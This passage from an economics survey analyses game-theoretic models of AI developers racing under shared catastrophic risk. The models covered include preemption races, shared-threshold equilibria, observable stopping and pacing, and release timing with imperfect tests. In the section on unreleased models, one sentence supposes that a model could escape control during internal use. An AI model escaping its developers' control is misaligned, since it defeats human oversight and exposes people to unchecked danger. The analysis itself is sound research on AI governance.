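Let H be the loss that one developer's failure imposes on the other. The rest of the example stays the same, with L = 100 and δ = 1, so the pioneer's threshold is still 1.96%. The rival that waits now expects (1 − λ)δ − λH, which is the value of the free evidence minus the harm. The pair gains from having a pioneer if

(1 − λ)(1 + 2δ) − λ(L + H) > 0, or λ < (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 2δ + L + H).

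With δ = 1, this threshold is 3/(3 + L + H). It is 2.91% if H is zero, as before, but 1.48% if H is 100. With H at 100 and a risk of 1.7%, the pioneer expects to gain 0.27, so it releases, while its rival expects to lose 0.72.

The turning point is the value of H at which the pioneer's threshold is also the pair's. At its threshold, the pioneer breaks even, so (1 − λ)(1 + δ) = λL. Using this to replace λ in the last term of the rival's expected gain turns that gain into

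(1 − λ)[δ − (1 + δ)H/L],

which is positive if H/L < δ/(1 + δ).

With δ = 1, release is too rare by the joint-profit benchmark if a failure costs the rival less than half of what it costs the pioneer, and too frequent if it costs the rival more than half. This turning point of one half rises to 0.8 if δ is 4, but it never reaches 1, so release is always too frequent when a failure costs both developers the same. Adding more rivals doesn't change the turning point if each of them loses H, because each also gets the same evidence.

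The turning point is much lower if the models are less alike. If the correlation ρ is one half, a safe release by the pioneer lowers the rival's risk from 1.96% to 0.98%, just below the highest risk that a single period of sales justifies. The evidence is worth almost nothing to the rival, so even an H of 1 makes release too frequent. Evidence carries over only between similar models, but a failure may also anger the public at developers whose models are different.

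H doesn't change what either developer does. If its rival waits, a developer never suffers H. If its rival releases, the developer faces the expected loss λH whether or not it also releases. The waiting game described earlier is therefore unchanged, although above the turning point some of its delays now benefit the two developers jointly.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a possible disaster, however large, will not make developers cautious if a developer would suffer the same harm whoever caused it.

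Suppose that two developers can each launch a powerful AI system. The system is worth V if it is safe, and launching it costs I. With probability λ it causes a catastrophe that costs each developer C. The developer that launches first keeps the share k of the value, and the other gets the rest. A developer's expected payoffs are:

Launch first: k(1 − λ)V − λC − I

Let the rival launch first: (1 − k)(1 − λ)V − λC

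Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (2k − 1)(1 − λ)V − I. The catastrophe has cancelled out, and a developer prefers to launch first if

V > I/[(2k − 1)(1 − λ)].

But launching has a positive expected payoff only if

V > (I + λC)/[k(1 − λ)].

If V lies above the first limit and below the second, it is in what the paper calls the "suicide region". A developer there launches although it expects to lose, because it expects to lose even more if its rival launches. With k = 1, I = 1 and a 10% risk, the region is as follows:

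| Cost of a catastrophe to each developer (C) | Developers launch if V is above | Launching has a positive expected payoff if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 |

Each extra unit of C raises the upper limit by λ/[k(1 − λ)], here 0.11. (The paper's formula for the growth of the region has the wrong sign, but its conclusion is correct.) The lower limit does not move, so a larger catastrophe means that more of the developers' launches are not worth the risk, but it does not make them launch more often. The paper concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone that C is large, would not slow the race by itself.

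A penalty that falls only on the developer that launches does not cancel out. In a winner-takes-all race, the paper finds that a penalty of 2C would align the launch decision with the two developers' joint interests. It suggests making developers post collateral that they forfeit if they launch without a safety certificate, but notes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. Sharing the prize also works. With C = 100 in the example above, the second-place developer would have to receive about 48% of the value.

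### Whether restraint would prevent the catastrophe

The cancellation holds only when a developer's alternative to launching is a launch by its rival. If the rival would otherwise hold back, the alternative is no launch at all. The paper notes that this is the case in a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

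The separate-market example shows the difference without any race for customers. Suppose that an unsafe model now causes a single catastrophe that costs each developer 100, even if both have released. At a risk of 5%, a developer can expect:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −4.05 |
| Developer releases | −3.10 | −3.10 |

A developer does better by making the same choice as its rival. If the rival releases, the developer faces the same danger either way and at least gets a period of sales by releasing too. Both releasing and both waiting are therefore stable outcomes, and both developers prefer waiting. If the loss rose from 100 to 10,000, a developer would still be 0.95 better off releasing when its rival does, but releasing alone would leave it 498 worse off instead of 3.10.

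Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same two possibilities in a race between countries. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay c. A country that does not accelerate while its rival does has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If the rival accelerates, c cancels, and accelerating is better. If the rival does not, a country prefers to hold back when

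c > (½ − x)(A − B).

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, a shared cost above 2 deters a country from accelerating alone. *Strategic Preemption* reaches a bleaker conclusion because it assumes that the race has already started and that the rival will go ahead by default.

Real rivals may respond to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm can see and respond to the other's pace. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when the danger is low, but it is no longer one when the danger is high. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

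The cancellation also requires the two developers to be equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose C is 100 and a developer believes its own system has an 8% risk and its rival's has a 12% risk. Launching first then reduces its expected loss by 4, which *Strategic Preemption* calls a "saviour premium". With I = 1, the developer would launch even a system that earned it nothing, and a larger catastrophe would make it hurry more. By the same arithmetic, a developer that knows it is less careful has a reason to let its rival go first. If both judged the risks correctly, the difference would favour the safer developer. The danger is that each may think it is the safer one, and the paper cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of such reasoning.

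If restraint makes a developer's own system safer, the prospect of a shared loss can keep it cautious even when its rival is reckless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or "pause", which means taking full precautions and moving more slowly. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state never causes one. In one setting, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that pauses against a racing rival has a 32% chance of winning. The paper's formulas imply that pausing is then the better reply to a pausing rival if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 0.76 times the prize, and the better reply even to a racing rival if the loss exceeds 2.2 times the prize. The second threshold rises to 8.9 when capability decides the winner more reliably, because a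 slower state is then less likely to win.

### When a second release adds to the danger

In the table above, a second release adds no danger because the models are either both safe or both unsafe. If the models differ, the second one may be unsafe even though the first is safe. By the formula for correlated models given earlier, the second release raises the probability of a catastrophe by

λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ).

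Suppose that each model has a 5% risk, that the rival is certain to release, and that releasing as well is worth 1 to a developer. It should stay out if the added probability times C is more than 1:

| Correlation (ρ) | Added probability of a catastrophe | Developer stays out if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 0.48% | 211 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 42 |
| 0 | 4.75% | 21 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, a catastrophe 211 times as large as the gain is enough to deter the developer. The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only if the second release adds no danger. *Strategic Preemption* meets this condition by ending the game at the first launch, so that one developer's launch replaces the other's. That may suit a system powerful enough to stop all later ones, but not today's AI models, which companies sell side by side.

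Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model also stops when one state succeeds, and that if the loser carried on, both the risk and the states' choices would change. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author says that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, a pause by both sides would be the only equilibrium above some level of risk.

Developers can still take too much risk when each adds its own share of the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each of N laboratories counts only one Nth of the danger that its research adds. Under the model's settings, three laboratories race at a research level of 50%. That level would fall to 3.1% if each laboratory counted the full danger from its own research, or to 0.33% if there were no contest for the prize. Racing at 50% requires both the contest and the undercounted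 danger, because the prize is more attractive to a laboratory that ignores most of the danger.

### A shared threshold that encourages caution

The threat of a shared disaster can also help rivals restrain themselves. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, studies people who draw water from the same reservoir. Rain refills it each year, but if they take too much in any year, salt water enters and ruins it for good. They know their present total is safe, but not how much more they could take. Each user decides whether to take more than their share of that total. The extra water at first benefits only that user, but everyone bears the added risk.

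The users experiment at most once. Suppose the reservoir holds 1 unit, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the users know 0.5 is safe. If they go straight to 0.7, they have a 60% chance of avoiding ruin. If they stop at 0.6 on the way, they have an 80% chance of surviving the first step and then a 75% chance of surviving the second, which is still 60% overall. Small steps do not reduce the danger, because users discover they have gone too far only after the reservoir is ruined, and a small overshoot does as much damage as a large one. Dividing the increase only delays the benefit. If they decide not to take more this year, they learn nothing and face the same choice next year, so they have no reason to change their minds.

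Users also take smaller steps when the safe total is higher, because they gain less from a further increase and have more to lose. Above a certain level, nobody wants to take more as long as the others do not. Diekert calls this the cautious equilibrium. In an example where each user's benefit is the square root of its consumption and next year counts 80% as much as this year, his formulas give these probabilities of ruin:

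| Safe total at the start | Single owner | Two users | Ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 43% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 21% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.7, ten users who care only about themselves behave exactly as a single owner would, without a treaty or a regulator. At 0.3, even their most cautious equilibrium is very reckless. Each user considers its own gain and only its own part of the loss. Each also ignores what the others would gain from learning that a higher total is safe, which pulls the other way but is too weak here to offset the recklessness. (Diekert chose a heavy discount on the future to make these effects easy to see. More patient users would be more careful.)

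The cautious equilibrium fails if the safe total is too low. With ten users, any safe total below 0.2 leaves them with so little to lose that they empty the reservoir at once. Mistrust can also destroy the cautious equilibrium, because a user that expects the others to empty the reservoir does best to grab what it can. A ruinous equilibrium therefore always exists alongside the cautious one. With ten users, caution is still the better choice over a wide range of safe totals, even if a user thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will grab. However, Diekert cites a laboratory experiment on a similar game in which participants failed to settle on caution, possibly because they could not talk to each other.

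Diekert shows that players take several steps if they cannot reach the level they want at once, as when developers must wait for more computing power. They may also move gradually if a larger overshoot does more damage. Either condition could explain why AI developers release more capable models again and again, despite the prediction of a single experiment. A delay before the disaster does not by itself lead to repeated experiments, although it lowers the expected loss from experimenting and so can make the single step larger.

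### Which assumptions decide whether a shared loss deters

In both models, players care only about themselves and a disaster hurts all of them equally. A shared loss deters a player by its size multiplied by the amount by which the player's restraint would lower the probability of disaster. The models make different assumptions about that amount and about what a player keeps if it holds back:

| Assumption | Suicide region | Diekert's cautious equilibrium |
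|---|---|---|
| What others do if one player holds back | The rival launches anyway | The others stay at the safe level |
| Effect of one player's restraint on the risk | None, because the rival's launch is equally dangerous | It removes the whole risk |
| What a player keeps by holding back | Little or nothing, because the winner takes almost everything | Its share of a safe income every year |

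The first two assumptions determine whether the loss cancels. In Diekert's ruinous equilibrium, the players have the same safe income to protect as in the cautious one, but they do not hold back, because they expect the others to destroy it. The third assumption determines how strongly a player is tempted to move first when its restraint would reduce the risk.

An AI developer with a profitable business in existing models has something to protect, as Diekert's users do. Its rivals' models also differ enough from its own that another release probably adds some danger. But if it is convinced that a rival will launch an equally dangerous system within weeks, and that only the first launch matters, it won't expect its own restraint to protect its business or anyone else.

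## When rivals can see each other slow down

By watching each other, competing developers can learn whether a model is safe and what their rival is doing, such as racing ahead or holding back. In Bonatti and Hörner's waiting game, seeing a rival's conduct led to more risky trials, because the absence of failures was reassuring only if the rival had started. But when one failure would harm everyone, seeing a rival's conduct can make developers more careful. The shared loss gives a developer a reason to hold back if its rival would then hold back too, but not if the rival will go ahead regardless.

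Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this effect on its own. They treat the danger as known, so nobody learns about safety from a release or a quiet period. The danger depends on how advanced the technology is, so the firms mainly decide how far and how fast to develop it.

### A stop that the rival can see

*Racing to Ruin* notes that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. The paper models two firms that start level and advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. A stop is permanent, which the August 2026 revision justifies by arguing that a firm might find it too costly to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. A firm that has stopped keeps selling what it has built, but its profit shrinks while its rival advances.

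While either firm is advancing, a disaster can occur at a yearly rate h, called the hazard. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leading technology improves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped advancing, a disaster can no longer occur.

Suppose that one firm has stopped and the other is considering whether to advance a little further. Advancing would raise all its later profits by some proportion, but it might also lose all of them. It should stop once

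proportional gain in profit from further progress ≤ h.

Both sides are rates per year. The discount rate does not appear, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.

In one of the paper's examples, a year of progress raises the value of a firm's product at a continuous rate of 0.3, and a one-year lead gives it 73% of the market. For two level firms, the prospect of taking customers adds another 0.5, so the proportional gain is 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year. The paper's formulas then imply:

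| Point at which the advance stops | Years of progress | Chance of a disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-profit benchmark | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound for competing firms | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound for competing firms | 3.5 | 78% |

Firms acting together would ignore the gain from taking each other's customers and stop when the hazard reached 0.3. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point. Such a firm already has most of the customers, so it has less to gain from going further. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival would go no further.

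The proof of the upper bound relies on each firm seeing the other stop. At the bound, a firm left to advance alone would stop at once, because its gain no longer exceeds the hazard. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. If it continued instead, it would do at best as well as if its rival stood still, and even then it would do better to stop. So neither firm goes further. The same argument works for more than two firms, reasoning backwards from the last one still advancing.

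Seeing a rival stop therefore limits how far competing firms go, but they still go further than is best for their joint profit. With these numbers, both firms go all the way to the upper bound in the equilibrium where everyone expects one particular firm to stop first. That firm has little reason to stop earlier, because its rival would continue alone and take its customers.

### When news of a stop arrives late

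Suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, which averages m years. In a simpler version of the model, the hazard is constant, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b. If h is greater than a and each could see the other stop at once, both would stop immediately. With a delay, a firm that stops first loses customers to a rival that has not yet noticed, and the danger continues in the meantime. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if

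m > (h − a + b)/(ra),

where r is the discount rate. With the paper's values of a = 0.5, b = 0.25, h = 1 and r = 0.1, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth 1.2. A firm that stops without its rival ever noticing gets 0.7. Because a joint stop is so valuable, even a small chance of a prompt response can justify stopping first. If the firms cared less about the future, with r at 0.5, a delay of more than three years would be enough to sustain the race.

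With a shorter delay, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing until it learns that the first has stopped, and then keeps its lead permanently. This is another war of attrition, but now each firm waits for the other to stop, and the danger continues while they wait.

Firms do not wait long to stop if they learn quickly that a rival has stopped. The firm that holds out longer gains only the lead it can build before that news arrives, while racing together for a year before stopping would cost each firm about five years of current profit, half of what stopping together at once is worth. *Racing to Ruin* shows that, under fairly mild conditions, firms overshoot the upper bound by an average amount roughly proportional to the delay in the news.

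### When the rival might never stop

The firms may also doubt that their rival would respond to a stop. In the paper, each firm believes that its rival may be a type that never stops. A developer that does not believe in the danger could be one example. The paper calls the other type "rational", meaning that it stops when stopping is in its interest.

Rational firms can show restraint in two ways. Both can stop at an agreed time, each without first seeing the other do so. Or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it hears the news. Suppose that each firm thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. With the same numbers as before, the expected payoffs in years of current profit are:

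| | Average delay of 3 years | 1 year | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever against a rival that also races | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop at the agreed time | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Race on, and stop only on news that the rival has stopped | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Stop first, while a rational rival waits for the news | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.31 |

With a three-year delay, keeping the agreement is better than waiting for proof, so stopping at the agreed time is an equilibrium, as is racing forever. If the delay is only one year, waiting for proof is better, because a firm that waits finds out sooner and takes less risk in the meantime. The agreement therefore breaks down. Stopping first is still worse for a firm than racing, so in every equilibrium the firms race until disaster strikes.

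With a three-month detection delay, a developer does better by stopping first than by racing, because a rational rival would soon stop too. With these numbers, as detection gets faster, one kind of restraint disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, and the other becomes possible only below about seven months.

Even then, restraint is not certain. With a three-month delay, the paper's formula allows a probability of up to 56% that two rational firms race forever. This limit falls below 0.5% if each firm thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational.

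If the chance is below about 4.7%, detection cannot prevent the race, however fast it is. The figure is this low because the technology in this example is so dangerous that a disaster would strike after a year on average. If h were 0.6 instead of 1, the minimum would be about 13%.

### Slowing down to let safety catch up

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development stops. A company that keeps a dangerous model in service might still face the danger afterwards. The paper shows that a firm in this position should stop only when

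proportional gain in profit ≤ h′/(r + h),

where h′ is the rate at which further progress raises the hazard. A high but constant hazard would not stop anyone, since the firm lives with the danger whether it advances or not. In the example with the 73% market share, the right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, so level firms with a gain of 0.8 would never reach the point where this rule tells them to stop. The upper bound also fails if firms can restart, because they may use the threat of restarting to support either more restraint or less.

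In their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge improves by itself at a constant speed g, below 1, and determines how far the more advanced firm can get without danger. If that firm passes this safety threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment, even during a pause, until safety knowledge catches up. Profits again depend on a and b.

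When both firms race, they advance at full speed whatever the danger. When both pace, they advance along the safety threshold at speed g and avoid the danger altogether. Suppose that both start on the threshold and that the hazard beyond it is constant. For each unit of its initial profit, a firm then gets

1/[r − g(a − b)] from joint pacing, and

1/[r − (a − b) + h] from joint racing.

Pacing pays more if

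h > (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a is 2, b is 1, r is 3, g is one half and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. The condition holds, since 0.9 exceeds 0.5. Pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345. (The unit of time is arbitrary and does not correspond to a year.)

This comparison alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. If each firm had to choose one speed and keep it forever, its payoffs would be:

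| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Firm always races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

Each firm does better by racing whether its rival races or paces, so both would race, although both would prefer joint pacing. They avoid this outcome only if they can respond to each other. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so a firm that starts a race immediately faces a racing rival. It then gets 0.345 instead of the 0.417 it would get if its rival kept pacing. Because 0.345 is less than the 0.400 from joint pacing, neither firm starts a race.

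Joint racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1 and expects its rival to race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races again, and 0.345 if it races from the start. The short safe period is not worth the lost lead, so the leader races, even though both firms would do better if both paced.

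At a hazard of 1.2, the same short slowdown would give the leader 0.322, compared with 0.313 from racing from the start. Racing is then no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even if it expected nothing in return. There are therefore three ranges of risk:

| Hazard beyond the safety threshold | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
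| Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

These results assume that firms respond only to their current positions. If firms can also respond to past conduct, they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)a, this threat can sustain lasting joint pacing from the threshold if and only if each firm prefers such pacing to joint racing.

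Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because firms that pace give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits of the middle range fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.9 rules out the racing equilibrium. If g drops below 0.1, a hazard of 0.9 no longer supports pacing. But if the hazard starts from zero and rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety, even very fast progress on safety does not always rule out racing.

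The pacing equilibrium also does not guarantee that firms already well past the threshold will slow down. They would have to pause and remain exposed to the danger until safety caught up. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms pause only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. If it is longer, they keep racing, because they would lose growth by pausing and be exposed to the danger for too long.

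### Progress that rivals cannot see before release

A firm can respond to a rival's racing only once it notices the racing. Developers use and test models internally before release, so a rival may not know how capable the newest ones are. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a more capable model and releasing it. In their setup, the rival cannot see the model before its release, and the model produces no profit or danger until then.

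A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead during the lag before its rival finds out. The rival then starts racing too, but it never closes the gap. In the example with the constant hazard, the formulas imply that firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09, because joint pacing has a smaller advantage over racing. At a hazard of 1 or more, the length of the lag does not matter, because a firm would not benefit from racing even if its rival never responded.

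If a developer spends longer testing a finished system before release, its rivals therefore learn later how far the developer has advanced. The model suggests that this could make it harder for developers to trust each other to slow down, unless the developer told its rivals or an outside evaluator about the system before releasing it.

The assumption that unreleased models are harmless matters here. If a model could escape control while still in internal use, secret racing would be dangerous before anyone else knew of it. The racing firm would also face this danger earlier, which would weaken its incentive to race.

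### Unequal firms, more rivals and unknown risks

Most of these results describe two identical firms. Suppose instead that progress is more profitable for one firm, so its value of a is 3 while the other's is still 2. At a hazard of 0.9, joint racing is worth 0.526 to that firm and joint pacing only 0.500. Lasting joint pacing is then impossible, even though the other firm still prefers it.

With more than two firms, one firm's restraint may achieve little. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. If one cuts its share from 50% to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three made the same cut. With a smaller prize for leadership, a slight slowdown by one laboratory would lead the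 others to speed up. The laboratories choose their shares once and cannot adjust them in response to what they later see, so the result does not contradict Fudenberg and Koh, but it does show how much restraint depends on being able to adjust.

Firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also decide once. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model implies that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. That response is encouraging, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard* shows it can be too weak to remove most of the danger.

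Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that the danger depends only on the leader's technology. If rivals close behind added to the danger, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for the remaining firms. *Racing to Ruin* suggests this might encourage them to continue longer.

The assumption that the hazard is known is harder to accept for AI. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and its rival believes it is 0.3. The rival expects 0.435 from joint racing and 0.400 from joint pacing, so it will not agree to pace, however well the two can observe each other. Evidence would make pacing possible if it persuaded the rival that the hazard is 0.9, but would rule it out if it persuaded both firms that the hazard is 0.3.

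Real developers would also have to work out why a rival had paused. It might be keeping an agreement, or it might have found something dangerous or run out of money. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn nothing about the danger from a rival's pause, and safety knowledge improves at the same speed whatever they do. If part of that knowledge came from released AI systems, pacing would slow its growth, and firms that paced would have to move even more slowly.

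## A two-firm model in which either error can occur

Choi and colleagues combine the waiting game and the race in a model where two firms compete for one market, learn from each other's releases and have tests that may miss a fault. In the waiting game, developers did not compete for customers, and in the race with perfect tests, they learned nothing from a release that they would not have learned by waiting. In the combined model, a change in the precision of the tests can be enough to shift the firms from releasing too little to releasing too much.

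### How the model works

Each of two developers either releases its model in the first period or tests it then and decides in the second period whether to release it. The test detects an unsafe model with probability β and never flags a safe one. Only the developer that runs the test sees the result, but everyone sees whether a released model fails. An unsafe model again fails as soon as it is released.

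As in the race with perfect tests, the developers share one market, and a developer that released a safe model first keeps the share k when the other joins. Profits and losses are proportional to market share, so a developer with half the market bears half of the loss L if its model fails.

A developer that waited while its rival released has two pieces of evidence, its own test result and the outcome of the rival's release, and they may conflict. Suppose the prior risk is 1.5%, β is 0.75 and ρ is one half. Passing the test lowers the developer's estimate of its own risk to 0.38%. If the rival's model proved safe, the estimate falls further, to 0.19%, but if the rival's model failed, it rises to 20%.

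With L = 100, one period of sales justifies a risk of at most 0.99%, so the developer would shelve its model after the rival's failure even though the model passed its own test. It would release the model despite that failure only if the test caught more than 99% of unsafe models.

### When the models are both safe or both unsafe

The calculation is simplest when ρ is 1, because one release then settles the question for both developers. With δ = 1, a developer can expect:

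| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | ½[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β²)L] | (1 − λ)(1 − k) |
| Developer releases early | (1 − λ)(1 + k) − λL | ½[2(1 − λ) − λL] |

The first cell contains β² because each developer tests privately. If both wait and the models are unsafe, the developers avoid a failure only if both tests detect the fault. If only one test misses it, the developer who ran that test releases and bears the whole loss.

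Three comparisons decide the outcome. For the pair, an early release by either developer or both brings 2(1 − λ) − λL, and waiting brings (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β²)L. Early release raises joint profit if

λ < 1/(1 + β²L).

A developer whose rival waits compares the two cells in the first column, and releases early if

λ < (2k + 1)/[2k + 1 + (1 + β²)L].

A developer whose rival releases early compares the two cells in the second column, and releases early too if

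λ < 2k/(2k + L).

The last condition does not depend on how precise the tests are, because a developer that waits learns everything it needs to know from its rival's result.

Suppose that L is 100, k is 0.75 and β is 0.75. Early release then raises joint profit up to a risk of 1.75%, but neither developer releases early above 1.57%. At a risk of 1.65%, for example, the expected profits are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
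|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Developer releases early | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Waiting is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore wait and expect 0.26 between them, although an early release would have brought them 0.32. This is the free-riding problem again, and the advantage of being first isn't large enough to overcome it. (Between 1.48% and 1.57%, one developer releases early and the other waits. That costs the pair nothing, since a second release would reveal nothing new.)

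Now let the tests catch 95% of unsafe models. Early release raises joint profit only up to 1.10%, but both developers release early up to 1.30%. At a risk of 1.2%, the expected profits are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Developer releases early | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Each developer now does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and get 0.39 each, although each would get 0.44 if both waited for their tests. Between 1.30% and 1.48%, both still release early if each expects the other to.

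More precise tests make waiting safer, so early release is worth less to the pair. A developer deciding alone responds more weakly, because if it waits it shares the later market and half of the benefit of safer waiting goes to its rival. The joint threshold therefore falls faster than the developer's own, and the two cross where 1/(1 + β²L) equals 2k/(2k + L), which gives

β = 1/√(2k).

With k = 0.75, this is about 0.82. All three thresholds are equal there:

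| Test precision (β) | Early release raises joint profit | Developer releases even if its rival waits | Developer releases if its rival does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | below 1.75% | below 1.57% | below 1.48% | Too little |
| 0.816 | below 1.48% | below 1.48% | below 1.48% | None |
| 0.90 | below 1.22% | below 1.36% | below 1.48% | Too much |
| 0.95 | below 1.10% | below 1.30% | below 1.48% | Too much |
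| 1 | below 0.99% | below 1.23% | below 1.48% | Too much |

The loss L does not appear in the formula for the crossing point, so a larger loss lowers all the thresholds but doesn't change which error the developers make. The first-mover advantage does affect which error they make. If k is 0.6, developers release too much only when the tests catch more than 91% of unsafe models, but if k is 1, 71% is enough.

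The weight of the future has a less obvious effect. For any δ, the crossing point is where

β² = 1 − (2k − 1)/[1 + (2k − 1)δ].

With k = 0.75, this gives a β of 0.91 if δ is 4 and 0.995 if δ is 100. A large future market makes developers eager to be first, as the race with perfect tests showed, but it also makes the evidence from an early release more valuable to them both. With δ = 100 and perfect tests, early release raises joint profit only if the risk is below 0.99%. If the tests miss 5% of unsafe models, early release raises joint profit at any risk up to 50%. The main reason is that δ multiplies losses as well as profits, so a fault that the tests miss causes a hundred times the loss in the second period. If the market grew but the harm from a failure did not, the difference would be much smaller.

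### What private tests do to the comparison

The joint-profit benchmark in this model assumes limited cooperation, in which the developers agree on release dates but don't share their test results. If they merged and ran a single test with β = 0.75, they would release early only if the risk were below 1.32%. If they ran both tests and released only after two passes, the threshold would be 1.06%. By either standard, competitors that release at risks of up to 1.57% are too hasty, although they release too little by the benchmark that Choi and colleagues use.

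The model also assumes that the two tests miss faults independently, but developers that use similar methods may miss the same faults. In the extreme case where the two tests always agree, the pair avoids a failure with probability β instead of β², and the crossing point falls to 1/(2k), or 0.67. Tests that catch 75% of unsafe models would then lead to too much early release instead of too little.

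Private results create another problem for a developer that waits. Suppose the two models are either both safe or both unsafe. If the rival stays out of the market after its test, it must have found a fault. A developer that has just released its model can therefore conclude from the rival's absence that its own model is unsafe too, but too late to avoid the loss.

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies this "winner's curse" in a race where only the first firm to invest earns anything. The project is either good for all the firms or bad for all of them, and each firm may receive bad news about it at a random time. When firms can keep bad news private, a lack of investment so far may mean that rivals have found a fault and given up. Each firm therefore has a reason to delay until its own evidence is stronger. The delay does not make the firms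 better off, because competition to be first drives everyone's expected profit to zero. In the model of Choi and colleagues, by contrast, the second firm can still win part of the market, so both keep some profit.

### How the error changes as risk rises

When correlation and testing are both imperfect, the model has too many parameters for a simple solution. Choi and colleagues therefore set L and δ to 1, so that a failure costs only as much as one period's profit. A developer would then release immediately at any risk below 50%, so Choi and colleagues consider only higher risks. When there are several equilibria, they pick the one best for the firms.

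The model has three regimes. As the risk rises, developers can first release too much, then too little, in each case for some but not all values of β and ρ. At very high risks they make no error, because they all correctly avoid releasing early. With k = 0.75, the first change comes at a risk of 60% and the second at about 73%.

No developer would knowingly release a model with a 60% chance of catastrophe, but the same order appears at lower risks when the loss is larger. With L = 100 and perfectly correlated models, too much early release is possible when the risk is between 0.99% and 1.48%, and too little when it is between 1.48% and 1.96%. Above 1.96%, early release isn't worth the risk even to the two developers together. The order makes sense because the gain from being first depends on both models being safe, while the evidence from a rival's release is most valuable when there is a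 serious chance that they aren't.

Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes a similar switch in a model where two firms choose when to adopt an invention that may or may not raise profits. Adoption becomes cheaper over time, and the first adoption shows both firms whether the invention works. Each firm tries to adopt first if success is likely, but would rather go second if it is unlikely. Hoppe points out that a small fall in the chance of success can therefore raise both firms' profits by turning a race into a waiting game.

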